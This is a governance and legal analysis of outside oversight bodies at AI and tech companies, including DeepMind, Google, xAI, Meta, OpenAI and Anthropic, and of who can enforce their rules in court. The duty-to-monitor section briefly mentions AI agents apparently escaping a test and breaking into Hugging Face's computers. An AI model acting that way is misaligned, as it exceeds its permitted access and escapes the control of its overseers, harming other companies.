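Stockholders need a very large majority vote to end Anthropic's Trust without the Trust's consent. A parent company that owns a laboratory outright can act alone because it is the only stockholder. Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. Over the next seven years, the two companies shut two panels of outside advisers and abandoned a plan to make DeepMind more independent. Elon Musk's xAI dropped a legal status that committed it to the public good, and hardly anyone noticed for a year. Meta's Oversight Board has lasted longer than the advisory panels, probably in part because its binding decisions place so little burden on Meta.

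### DeepMind's ethics board

Google paid $600 million for DeepMind and promised to set up an ethics board to oversee how it used the technology. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, had spent much of 2013 negotiating terms that would give the laboratory Google's money and computing power without losing control of its work.

The public learned what the board could do only in 2019, when Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, an article in The Economist's 1843 magazine, reported that the companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. According to the article, the agreement gave the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever the laboratory might create it, and stopped Google from seizing DeepMind's intellectual property on its own. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that DeepMind had solid legal backing and that the board was not a cosmetic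 concession.

On paper, the board's power went further than that of OpenAI's safety committee, which can stop a release but doesn't control the technology. But it applied only to technology that did not yet exist, and outsiders don't know who was supposed to decide when that technology had arrived. Another source told Hodson that DeepMind's three founders all sat on the board, so it may have protected DeepMind from Google more than it protected the public from either company. DeepMind kept the members' names secret and would not answer detailed questions about the agreement.

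The founders apparently wanted more than the contract gave them, because they spent years asking Google for greater independence. They proposed, among other things, giving DeepMind the same legal structure as a nonprofit, because they argued that no single company should control such powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had refused. Google told DeepMind that the idea made no sense after all the money Google had invested, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, The Verge's account of the story.

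DeepMind depended heavily on its parent company's money. It lost £282 million in 2017, when it billed other companies in the group £54 million, and its loss reached £477 million in 2019. But it had some leverage, since many researchers were loyal to Hassabis and could have gone to Google's rivals. OpenAI's staff later showed how effective a threat to leave can be, but they had an offer from Microsoft, which would also have paid for the computing power. There is no public sign that DeepMind's founders had a similar offer or threatened to leave.

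Hassabis told staff on a video call in April 2021 that the talks were over, Fudzilla reported. A council made up mostly of senior Google executives would now review DeepMind's work. Its members included Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who had moved to Google the year before. Without mentioning that Google had turned it down, DeepMind told The Verge that it had "discussed and explored different structures" and was proud to have both operational autonomy and its parent's full support.

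The Journal's report did not mention the Ethics Board either. The public has no way to find out whether the agreement is still in force, though it could one day matter a great deal if it is.

### DeepMind Health's independent reviewers

In July 2015, DeepMind began working with the Royal Free, a public hospital trust in London, and in February 2016 it founded DeepMind Health, a unit led by Suleyman. The unit's main product, Streams, was an app that alerted doctors and nurses to patients with acute kidney injury. DeepMind needed patients' records to test the app, and Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner, later found that the Royal Free had broken data protection law by supplying them.

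Suleyman chose nine outside reviewers for the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, and wrote in its first annual report (2017) that the company needed people "to yell at us". The reviewers elected Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, as chair. They set their own agenda, hired experts without asking for approval and signed no non-disclosure agreements. DeepMind's only condition was that they publish a report every year. It gave them £50,000 a year for staff and outside experts, and when they spent £59,315 in the first year, it agreed to pay more.

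They spent the money on a legal opinion on the use of patient data, security tests, and a review of how easily hospital staff could use the app. The report noted that clinicians could not operate the screens in surgical gloves. DeepMind then fixed or started fixing the security weaknesses the tests had found. In comments published by the Science Media Centre, Hetan Shah, who ran the Royal Statistical Society, urged other companies to copy the arrangement.

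Hodson reported that one reviewer, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017 because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than to real oversight. He had asked for the powers of a non-executive director, and people familiar with the request said that Suleyman scoffed at it. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. Huppert answered that the panel was more radical than a board seat because its members could speak freely, while directors have to keep company business confidential. Both had a point, since the reviewers could embarrass DeepMind in public, which few directors can do, but could not make it change anything.

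The second report, by the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018), came out in June and set out 12 principles, including openness about contracts and a promise not to seek excessive profits from public services. The reviewers planned to judge DeepMind against them every year. They again criticised DeepMind for not explaining its relationship with Google and asked it to clarify how it meant to make money, as reported in Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018). They also agreed to new terms, under which reviewers would receive £6,157 a year and DeepMind would have the final say on appointments and get at least five working days' notice of anything they published outside the annual report.

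DeepMind assessed itself against the principles for the 2018 report, but there was no second round. In *Scaling Streams with Google*, published on 13 November 2018, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced that the Streams team would join Google, calling it "a major milestone". Research Professional News reported that the panel would be wound up as a result. According to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*, DeepMind said the panel had been set up to oversee a British business and was "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international one.

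The companies could have kept the panel to review the app's use in British hospitals, since Google was going to keep providing the same app to the same hospitals. Its nine members, chosen for their knowledge of British health care and technology, would have struggled to supervise a global business, but they could have continued that narrower work. Instead, the reviewers lost their role just as Google's involvement with patient data, their greatest worry, was about to increase. According to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report from April 2019, members had also questioned their access to information and whether DeepMind could stay independent.

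The hospitals were in a stronger position than the reviewers because, according to DeepMind, their contracts would move to Google only if they consented. Hodson found that DeepMind gave them only three days' notice of the announcement, although Suleyman had promised in 2016 that nobody would ever link patient data to Google accounts or products. The transfer took about 10 months, and Google then said it would continue working with three hospital trusts, according to Fierce Biotech's *DeepMind's health team makes the jump to Google* (2019). A fourth trust, Yeovil, had signed a contract with DeepMind but was not among the three, so it may have refused. The Information Commissioner also said she expected the safeguards from her audit to stay in place. The contracts and the regulator's requirements survived the reorganisation, but the panel that DeepMind had created voluntarily did not.

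### Google's external council

Google announced an outside council on AI, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, on 26 March 2019 and cancelled it on 4 April. The council was meant to complement Google's internal process for applying its AI Principles, the ethical rules it had published in June 2018. Google asked eight people to advise it on subjects such as facial recognition and biased algorithms. According to *Google Terminates AI Ethics Council After One Week* (Adams, 2019), they were to meet four times in 2019 and make recommendations, but the reported plan gave them no power to stop a product.

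Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry* reported that, within a week of the council's announcement, one person had declined the invitation and Google employees had petitioned against another. Critics objected to the appointment of the leader of a right-wing think tank. Google then added a note to its original announcement, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019), saying that the council "can't function as we wanted" and that it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

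Google closed the council because many of its own employees would not accept the people it had chosen, and closing it was easier than defending the choice or replacing one member. The closure was not meant to silence unwelcome advice, since the members had not yet had time to give any. Nobody outside Google had a right to object. The council might have had more defenders if it had already published useful work.

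### xAI's benefit-corporation status

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, which is similar to a Delaware public benefit corporation. The company's stated purpose was to have a positive effect on society and the environment. Nevada law also required it to have an outsider assess its progress every year and to publish a report, as The Decoder explained at the time.

xAI gave up the status on 9 May 2024 without announcing it. Musk was then in the middle of a legal fight with OpenAI, which he accused of abandoning its charitable mission. A year later, Fortune (2025) was still naming xAI as an example of a public benefit corporation, and Musk's own lawyers described it as one in a court filing that month. The public found out after Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, uncovered xAI's corporate records and CNBC reported on them. The change was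 in filings with Nevada's secretary of state, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, so anyone who had thought to look could have found it.

The campaigners accused xAI of using the status for publicity. The company gave no explanation, but the accusation is plausible, since xAI had apparently never published the expected reports. If so, the status made little difference to how xAI behaved, and the public lost very little when the company dropped it.

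The year of silence after xAI's benefit status ended is a warning about commitments that exist only in a company's legal form. Nobody outside management had a job that depended on that status, so outsiders had little reason to notice the change. If Anthropic abolished its Trust, five trustees would know immediately, and some of them might tell a journalist.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta created the Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds the Board, but the Board operates independently, according to Reuters' *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*. The money passes through a separate trust, which makes it harder for Meta to punish an unwelcome ruling by cutting the Board's budget.

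The Board's rulings on individual posts are binding, but its recommendations about policy are not. In the Oversight Board's *Multiple Case Decision* (2025), issued on 23 April, a majority found that Meta should not have left up two posts about immigration, while a minority thought the company should remove such posts only if they incited imminent violence or discrimination. Meta promised on its page about the case, *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2025), to comply within seven days. (It also promised to "reinstate" the posts, which must be a mistake, since the Board had objected to Meta leaving them up.) The Board also recommended that Meta study how its new rules on hateful conduct might harm people's rights, and Meta marked this recommendation "Assessing Feasibility".

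Meta had announced those rules on 7 January 2025, when it cut back fact-checking and relaxed its limits on what users could say about immigration and gender identity. The Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* (2025) criticised the company for announcing the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", without publishing any prior assessment of their effect on human rights. The Board could criticise the changes publicly but could not delay or reverse them.

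Some critics think the Board was too mild. A writer for Tech Policy Press (2025) called its first response to the January changes an "ill-considered quasi-endorsement", because the Board had welcomed Meta's new emphasis on free speech. The Board publicly rebuked Meta more than three months later. It may have been reluctant to confront the company, or it may have wanted to study the changes first.

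The same division of power would be a serious weakness at an AI company. An outside panel could have the power to block any model that scores above 50 on a test of dangerous abilities, while the company sets that limit. If the panel blocked a model that scored 60, the company could obey, raise the limit to 70, and release its next model with a score of 65. The panel would have achieved only a delay, even though the company never defied it. On paper, OpenAI's safety committee avoids this problem because it can stop a release that the company's own thresholds would allow.

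### Why some bodies lasted longer

| Body | Money | Published work | Legal backing | Remit | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind's Ethics Board | Not known | None known | Contract between DeepMind and Google | AGI only | Not known |
| DeepMind Health's reviewers | Yearly budget from DeepMind | Two annual reports | A pledge | One unit's health work | Wound up after nearly three years, when the unit moved |
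| Google's external council | Not known | None | None known | AI across Google | Cancelled after nine days |
| xAI's benefit status | Not applicable | None known | Nevada law | Whole company | Dropped after about a year |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Separate trust that Meta funds | Rulings and recommendations | Meta's commitment to obey rulings | Individual posts | Still issuing rulings in 2025 |

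Separate funding helps an oversight body survive a dispute with management, but a larger budget would not have saved DeepMind Health's review panel. The panel lost its role because DeepMind moved the business it supervised into another company. Its annual reports made the closure harder to hide, because journalists knew by 2018 what the panel did and DeepMind had to explain why it was ending.

A contract is stronger if an outsider is a party to it. The hospitals could withhold their consent because Google did not own them. But if Google broke its agreement with DeepMind, the obvious party to complain would be DeepMind, whose only stockholder is Google.

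Meta's Oversight Board has probably lasted this long largely because its remit is narrow. Removing two posts costs Meta practically nothing, whereas a body that delays a leading AI model could cost its developer billions of dollars. The Board's survival is therefore weak evidence that an AI company would tolerate a safety body with binding powers over releases. Meta might have ended the Board sooner if it could also have blocked the January 2025 changes.

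Critics could ask a company for commitments that would have helped DeepMind Health's reviewers: several years of funding committed in advance, a requirement that any new owner of the supervised work keep the oversight body, and permission for the body to publish a final report before it closes. Someone other than the parent company has to be able to enforce these promises. The hospitals might have done so by making the panel's survival a condition of moving their contracts to Google. At OpenAI, the attorneys general had similar leverage because the company wanted their agreement to its restructuring.

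## Who can enforce the rules in court

When DeepMind Health moved to Google, the hospitals could enforce their contracts in court, but the reviewers had only a pledge. Any rule about how an AI company governs itself is similarly weak if nobody can go to court when the company breaks it. Courts generally grant standing, the right to bring a case, only to people whose own rights or interests are at stake, so concern about a company's conduct is not enough.

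The people these structures exist to protect usually can't enforce them. OpenAI's mission is to make AGI benefit all of humanity, but the public has no standing to enforce that mission in court. People can sue over injuries that a product has already caused, and Fortune reports that OpenAI faces several wrongful death suits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to self-harm and violence. But the families in those suits can't ask a judge to rule that OpenAI's directors neglected the mission. Only a few stockholders, officials, trustees and donors can do that.

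### Suing the directors of a benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation's directors must weigh the interests of people the company affects, but under section 365 of the Delaware Code they owe those people no duty. For example, the directors of a benefit corporation that runs a chemical plant must consider the interests of the town next door, but the town has no claim against them if they do this poorly.

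Directors also have strong protection against stockholders. A balancing decision is lawful if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Suppose directors release a model that would earn $2 billion, and most experts put the expected harm to outsiders at $5 billion. Even a judge who thought the release was a terrible decision would have to uphold it if a sensible person could have estimated the harm at $1 billion. With a new technology, a sensible person could usually reach an estimate that low.

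Directors who fail even this test are unlikely to owe damages. Delaware companies can excuse their directors from damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Unless the charter provides otherwise, directors without a conflict of interest are not disloyal or acting in bad faith merely because they balance competing interests badly. A court could still order the company to change course.

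Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and section 367 requires the plaintiffs to own at least 2% of the shares between them. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, they need either 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At Anthropic's expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% is $30 billion. While a company of that value is private, hardly anyone outside its founders and largest backers can sue. Once its shares are listed, $2 million of stock is enough. OpenAI is private, so at its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, plaintiffs would need about $17 billion of stock.

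Easier access to court may not achieve much. A stockholder would normally bring a derivative suit, on the company's behalf, so any damages would go to the company. If a court awarded Anthropic $1 billion, someone with $2 million of its stock would be about $1,300 better off. Before suing, the stockholder would also have to ask the board to bring the case itself, or show that the directors could not judge the request fairly.

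Stockholders can also use the rule to challenge caution. A fund with $2 million of a listed company's stock could sue the directors for delaying a launch too long. The directors would probably win, but they would face the same trouble and expense as directors who had been reckless. If the Trust's Class T share fell into the wrong hands, the balancing duty would be the main safeguard left, and it would be up to stockholders to enforce it against Anthropic's directors.

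Stockholders have a better argument on safety and security, because OpenAI's charter lets directors consider only the mission on those issues. A plaintiff would have to prove only that the directors considered something they had to ignore, not that they balanced competing interests badly. Board minutes in which directors approved a risky launch to meet a revenue target would be strong evidence. Whitmer, the lawyer who helped write the Not For Private Gain letters, told 80,000 Hours that this rule makes a stockholder suit more likely to succeed, though he assumed that the 2% threshold would apply. The largest stockholders are unpromising plaintiffs, because the nonprofit's directors would mostly be suing themselves and Microsoft makes money from OpenAI's technology.

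Rob Wiblin, the podcast's host, doubted that a judge could decide what was reasonable on AI safety before anything had gone wrong. Whitmer mostly agreed that it would be difficult, but pointed out that courts regularly handle disputes about complicated technology and that Delaware's courts are unusually good at corporate cases.

### Who can sue over Anthropic's Trust

The company and groups of long-standing, sufficiently large stockholders can enforce the trust agreement. Morley and colleagues, who drafted the agreement, present this as a way to keep the trustees accountable. It gives the company and those stockholders a claim against trustees who misbehave, but it offers little help to someone who thinks the company is misbehaving.

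If the trustees left two of their board seats empty for a year, management or large investors could sue to make them act. But management would benefit from the vacancies, and most large investors would not miss directors chosen to restrain the company. If the trustees instead replaced three directors to stop a profitable launch, both groups would have strong reason to sue. They could argue that the trustees had neglected profit, which is part of the Trust's purpose. Trustees who had acted honestly would probably win, but the prospect of a lawsuit could discourage them from replacing the directors.

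The lawyers did not say how much stock stockholders must hold, or for how long, to enforce the rules. A long holding requirement would exclude people who buy shares when the company goes public, at least at first, so the most likely enforcers are the founders and early investors. A state attorney general can enforce a charitable trust, but Anthropic's Trust is probably not charitable in the legal sense, because its purpose includes the company's profit.

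If Anthropic broke its promises to the Trust, for instance by withholding information, the trustees could presumably sue as parties to the agreement and as holders of the Class T share. They would need money for lawyers. They can ask the company for resources, but it can refuse clearly unreasonable expenses, and it might well consider a lawsuit against itself to be one. Critics could ask Anthropic to set aside a legal budget for the trustees that management can't withdraw.

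Even a body that can afford to sue may not get what it wants. Fortune counts only three companies that have ever had mission guardians who could override investors: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to keep an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. In 2022 that board sued to stop Unilever from selling the brand's Israeli business. A judge refused to block the sale, and the two sides settled.

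### How the attorneys general could act against OpenAI

OpenAI is unusual among leading AI companies in having public officials who can enforce its governance rules. According to 80,000 Hours, the October 2025 agreements entitle the attorneys general of California and Delaware to two meetings a year with the nonprofit's board and four with senior staff. The attorneys general also get 21 days' notice of changes that might undermine their oversight.

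If the nonprofit's directors decided to let management overrule the Safety and Security Committee, OpenAI would have to warn the attorneys general, who could ask for reasons, object and try to negotiate. If OpenAI went ahead anyway, they could ask a court to enforce its agreement with them. They could also sue the directors for neglecting the charity's purpose, as they could before 2025. The suit over the agreement would be easier to win, because a judge would only have to compare OpenAI's actions with its written promises.

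The agreements are less useful against conduct that OpenAI does not have to announce. If managers briefed the committee too late for it to consider a release properly, the officials would find out only if somebody told them. Campaigners can't enforce the agreements in court, so although Not For Private Gain has rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with several of its promises, it has to persuade an official to act.

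Both attorneys general are elected, and Whitmer thought politics had affected how hard they pushed in 2025. He mentioned press speculation that an implied threat by OpenAI to leave California had influenced officials there. But since California's lawsuit of November 2026, OpenAI has known that the state attorney general's office is willing to take it to court.

### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk got further than any other private person in trying to enforce OpenAI's founding promises, because he could sue as a donor. He gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for office rent. In August 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in federal court, and Microsoft also became a defendant.

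Musk's main claim was breach of charitable trust. He argued that he had donated to OpenAI on condition that it remain a nonprofit and keep its technology open source, and that its leaders had broken both conditions. He also claimed that they had unjustly enriched themselves and that Microsoft had helped with the breach. He dropped his fraud claims days before the trial, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

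OpenAI (2025) asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to end the case without a trial, arguing that Musk had no standing and that his gifts had created no trust. She had already refused to freeze the restructuring in March 2025, but Fortune (2025) reported that she was inclined to stop the for-profit company from escaping the nonprofit's control if Musk's donations had created a trust. Without a trust, he could not sue.

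Her January 2026 ruling, FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), explains how California came to let donors sue. Before 1964 only the state's attorney general could enforce a charitable trust. The California Supreme Court then extended the right to people with a "special interest", such as trustees, partly because leaving the job to a single office was impractical. In 2005 another California court let a donor sue UCLA's foundation over a professorship the donor had paid for and UCLA had not properly filled. The judge concluded that Musk was in a similar position.

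OpenAI also argued that Musk had given up his rights by donating through donor-advised funds, which legally owned the money before passing it on. The judge disagreed, because that reasoning would leave many charitable gifts with no one to enforce them. She left the question of whether Musk had attached conditions to his gifts for trial. A gift for a specific purpose can create a trust, but a gift for a charity's general purposes does not. The ruling may therefore help large donors who write their conditions down, but it does not help the public or someone who gave $50 through a website.

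The lawsuit also produced much evidence about OpenAI's governance. In September 2017 Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless it committed to remaining a nonprofit, and Altman told him he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. That November Brockman wrote in his private notes that if they turned OpenAI into a benefit corporation three months later, "then it was a lie". But Musk had himself suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla. Altman also sent him draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018, and Musk did not reply.

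After creating the subsidiary in 2019, OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property there, which left the nonprofit with legal control and little else. In February 2022 Altman shared a restructuring plan with Microsoft that aimed, in part, to remove the nonprofit from formal control. OpenAI announced a similar plan to the public nearly three years later. The stated reason for the 2022 plan was "private benefit risk", the danger that a charity ends up serving private interests, so the motive may have been partly legal. Still, in 2023 Altman told Congress that the structure protected the mission well.

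According to the court record, the profit caps allowed investors in the 2019 subsidiary to receive more than $250 billion before the nonprofit got the rest. If the caps had totalled $250 billion, and the nonprofit's own capped stake was 2%, its old terms would have been worth more than a 26% stake once total payouts passed about $330 billion. That threshold was $1.3 trillion in the earlier illustration, which assumed caps of $1 trillion. But later investments had their own caps. Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, for example, carried rights to $60 billion, rising by 20% a year from 2025.

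The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026, with a nine-member jury whose verdict would only advise the judge. Much of what the public knows about Altman's dismissal and the safety committee's two formal delays comes from testimony at the trial. On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jurors unanimously decided that Musk had sued too late. According to Schrager in the Daily Journal, the verdict arrived while an expert was explaining to the judge how Musk's donations had led to $134 billion of OpenAI's value.

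Musk's main claim had a three-year time limit, so it failed if he knew, or should have known, about the alleged wrong before August 2021. He argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he learned the full extent only in 2023. But he had received the 2018 terms, and in September 2020 he wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Michigan Public (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict that day and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it.

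The jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to the verdict form in The Decoder (2026). They did not decide whether a trust existed, whether OpenAI had breached it or whether Microsoft had helped it do so. They also did not decide OpenAI's defence that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The verdict therefore does not mean that a court approved the restructuring.

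It is hard to sue over a gradual change. A donor who sues at the first step may hear that nothing improper has happened yet, and one who waits for proof may be too late. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring a suit to enforce a charitable trust, another reason officials matter more than donors.

Musk said he would appeal, though the judge suggested this would be difficult, according to Fortune (2026). His antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft are still pending, so he could not appeal immediately without a separate judgment on the claims he had lost. He asked for one on 19 May. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), an autumn review of the case in Chinese, reports that the judge had not yet granted his request and that Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. She had also appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute. A settlement could leave the charitable trust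 question permanently unresolved.

### The directors' duty to monitor

Delaware directors also have a duty to keep themselves informed about serious problems. The duty comes from the 1996 *Caremark* case, in which stockholders sued the directors of a health care company that had paid about $250 million over alleged illegal payments to doctors. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them the information they need. He also called a claim that directors had failed in this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

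Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the duty of oversight in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. Directors can breach it by failing to set up any reporting system, or by setting one up and then consciously failing to oversee it, for example by ignoring warnings.

For years such cases almost always failed early. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and did not regularly discuss the subject, and managers had not passed on worrying test results. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food regulations and that inspectors had visited its plants. The court answered that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that only made ice cream, so the directors needed their own system for hearing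 about it. In 2021 a judge relied on *Marchand* to let Boeing's stockholders sue over the 737 MAX crashes, and the directors' insurers later paid $237.5 million to settle.

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe safety as central to their purpose, so their directors could hardly claim that it was a side issue. But both companies have safety committees, and directors who can produce minutes of regular meetings have probably done most of what *Marchand* requires. A committee that meets every quarter and misses everything important might still protect the board. (OpenAI's committee belongs to the nonprofit, so a plaintiff could ask what system the company's own directors had, but most of its members sit on both boards.)

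Directors who ignored warnings would be easier to sue if the warnings had reached them. OpenAI's staff noticed trouble weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but there is no public evidence that the directors knew. They certainly know now, so if agents escaped from another test in the same way, a plaintiff could cite the first incident as the warning.

The duty mainly covers breaches of the law. In 2009 a Delaware judge refused to hold Citigroup's directors liable for failing to foresee its losses on subprime mortgages, because judging business risk is the board's job. A dangerous release that broke no law might also count as business risk, even if it broke the company's own safety policy. But California and the European Union now regulate frontier models, and breaking into another company's computers can be illegal regardless of the AI rules. As legislators turn safety promises into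 legal requirements, stockholders will have more grounds to sue.

This kind of suit has advantages over one about how a benefit corporation's directors balanced competing interests. The 2% threshold covers only balancing claims, so a stockholder with a single share could probably bring an oversight suit. Failing in bad faith to monitor the company is a form of disloyalty, so a charter can't excuse directors from paying damages for it. Officers have had a similar duty within their own areas since a 2023 case about McDonald's. This matters at OpenAI because the mission-only rule does not apply to officers.

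But the suit recovers only what the company has lost, for example through fines, legal settlements and departing customers. If a model did $50 billion of damage to strangers and they recovered $1 billion from the company, the stockholders could sue the directors for roughly that $1 billion, but not for the other $49 billion.

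## What outsiders would need to see

A stockholder who suspects that directors ignored a safety warning has to prove what the directors knew, and most of the evidence is in minutes the company holds. Anyone else who wants to judge an oversight body has the same difficulty and usually lacks a stockholder's right to ask for the minutes.

Companies tend to announce a new trust or committee in a blog post, but its powers come from a charter, trust agreement, contract or board resolution. If a company announces that a committee can stop a release, but the board resolution only lets it make recommendations, the committee can't stop the release.

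Summaries also leave out conditions. Anthropic announced, correctly, that the Trust would come to elect most of the board. But loops notes that under earlier versions of the charter, some decisions needed the approval of either 61% of the directors or the one director elected by preferred stockholders. Anthropic had not published the agreement listing those decisions. Three of five directors is 60% of a board, and four of seven is about 57%, so the Trust's majority could not have met the 61% condition by itself. The list may have contained only the usual protections for investors, such as a say over new preferred shares, but outsiders could not tell. The condition is no longer in the charter.

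Even complete governing documents show only what a body may do. To learn what it has done, outsiders need minutes, letters to management or a list of its decisions. The public knows about the two formal delays by OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) because Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI does not seem to have announced either.

### Which documents are public

The table gives the document that would prove each claimed power at Anthropic and OpenAI, and its status in late November 2026.

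| Claimed power | Document that would prove it | Public? | Still unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Trust elects and removes certain directors | Anthropic's charter | Yes | Why seats stayed empty, and whom the trustees considered |
| Trustees can get information from Anthropic | Trust agreement | Yes, since 26 October 2026 | How often they asked, and whether Anthropic refused |
| Stockholders can change the Trust without its consent | Trust agreement and charter | Yes, since 26 October 2026 | Whether anyone has threatened to do it |
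| Trustees can choose any director they like | Voting agreement | Apparently not | Whether it ever limited their choice |
| Anthropic's early investors have a say in some decisions | Investors' rights agreement | Yes, since 26 October 2026 | Which decisions were on the older, unpublished list |
| OpenAI's nonprofit appoints and removes the company's directors | OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation | Yes, from the State of Delaware | Whether it has ever considered removing one |
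| OpenAI's directors consider only the mission on safety and security | The same certificate | Yes, from the State of Delaware | What OpenAI counts as "safety and security" |
| The SSC can stop a release | The nonprofit board's written consent of September 2024 | No | How many members must agree, and whether the full board can overrule them |
| OpenAI Group must obey the SSC | Contract between the nonprofit and the company | No | What the company must submit, and what happens if it doesn't |

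(OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation is a different document from the OpenAI Charter, the company's 2018 statement of principles.)

Anyone can buy a Delaware company's certificate of incorporation from the state, so neither company could have kept its certificate secret. The state does not hold OpenAI's written consent or its contract with the nonprofit, the two documents that would show whether the committee can stop a launch. Outsiders will see them only if OpenAI or a court releases them. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI could easily settle much of the uncertainty by publishing the relevant contract language.

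### How the Trust's terms came out

In 2023 Anthropic published a summary of its Trust, and Morley and colleagues, the company's own lawyers, followed with a fuller account of the trustees' rights and the routes for amendment. These were outsiders' only sources, and neither gave the size of the supermajority that could override the trustees.

The lawyers' account also left open what the trustees' duty to combine profit with the mission requires. It might require them to replace directors who stop making money, or only forbid them to ignore profit altogether. A court would decide this from the wording of the trust agreement, which outsiders could not read.

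*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* counted three public sources on the Trust in 2024. Outsiders then obtained Anthropic's charter from Delaware, and it supplied dates and figures. In the comments on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, one reader called it good news but remained "somewhat suspicious", and there was still confusion about a clause on page 18. Part of the difficulty was that the charter relied on other agreements. Even its definition of "Founders" was in the unpublished voting agreement, according to loops, who asked Anthropic on 7 October 2026 to publish that agreement and the trust agreement without waiting for the flotation.

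Later that month, three different accounts of the Trust's powers appeared within a week. On 21 October, CNA reported that the Trust could appoint most of the board and advised Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risk. The next day, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described an opaque trust that could also block important decisions, on terms Anthropic had not disclosed. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October, and the cover mentions only the Trust's power to elect and remove directors. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that the filing explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy.

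The Journal may have meant the Trust's indirect influence through directors, or its right to advance notice of certain transactions. But an investor reading the article that morning would reasonably have concluded that the trustees had a veto, and would have had no document to check that against.

The filing settled most of this. Rijo lists 33 exhibits, including five charter and bylaw documents, the investors' rights agreement and, as exhibits 99.1 and 99.2, the trust and founder agreements. The trust agreement thus became public three years after the lawyers described it and four days after the Journal's complaint. Number 99 is the catch-all category for exhibits, which suggests that Anthropic did not think the rules specifically required it to file the agreement. Critics should therefore ask Anthropic to promise to publish any later amendments.

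Rijo lists a stockholders' agreement but no voting agreement. The stockholders' agreement may have replaced the voting agreement, since voting agreements among a start-up's investors usually end when the company goes public. If so, the old agreement matters mainly for understanding past events, such as whether it influenced the Trust's choice of directors.

Publication also let independent readers go beyond the company's own summary. The prospectus cover does not explain what employees can vote on, but within two days Mowshowitz had concluded from the full text that they could help the founders to overrule the Trust. A prospectus is also more reliable than a blog post because investors can sue over a material falsehood in it. (The securities regulator does not vouch for the contents, as the cover warns.)

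The filings contain much less about how the Trust has behaved. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warns investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. Investors can't tell from this warning whether the trustees have ever asked for a delay.

Some redactions in commercial contracts also affect governance. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and that Anthropic has blacked out the targets. Suppose the next target is $100 billion and delaying a model by three months would cut revenue to $95 billion. Directors considering the delay would know that it could put Google's money at risk. If they approved the launch instead, outsiders would not know how much pressure they had been under.

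Anthropic published the trust agreement when it wanted to sell shares, after critics had asked for it for years. The same could happen at OpenAI, which Not For Private Gain reports is planning to go public in 2027 or sooner. OpenAI might then have to file the contract that gives the SSC its rights as a material contract. The written consent could easily stay private, because it is an internal record of the nonprofit, which would not be selling the new shares.

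### OpenAI's first report on its mission

The October 2025 agreements require OpenAI Group to publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain listed eight things that the first report should cover:

- what counts as a "safety and security" decision, preferably in the words of the contract;
- when and how the SSC has used its powers, its part in the decisions before the Hugging Face break-in, and the text of the written consent;
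- how much money, staff and access to OpenAI's technology the committee gets, in figures that readers can compare from year to year;
- what OpenAI told the committee about safety incidents and what the committee did in response;
- how directors who sit on both boards have handled conflicts between their duties, and whether the nonprofit has its own lawyers;
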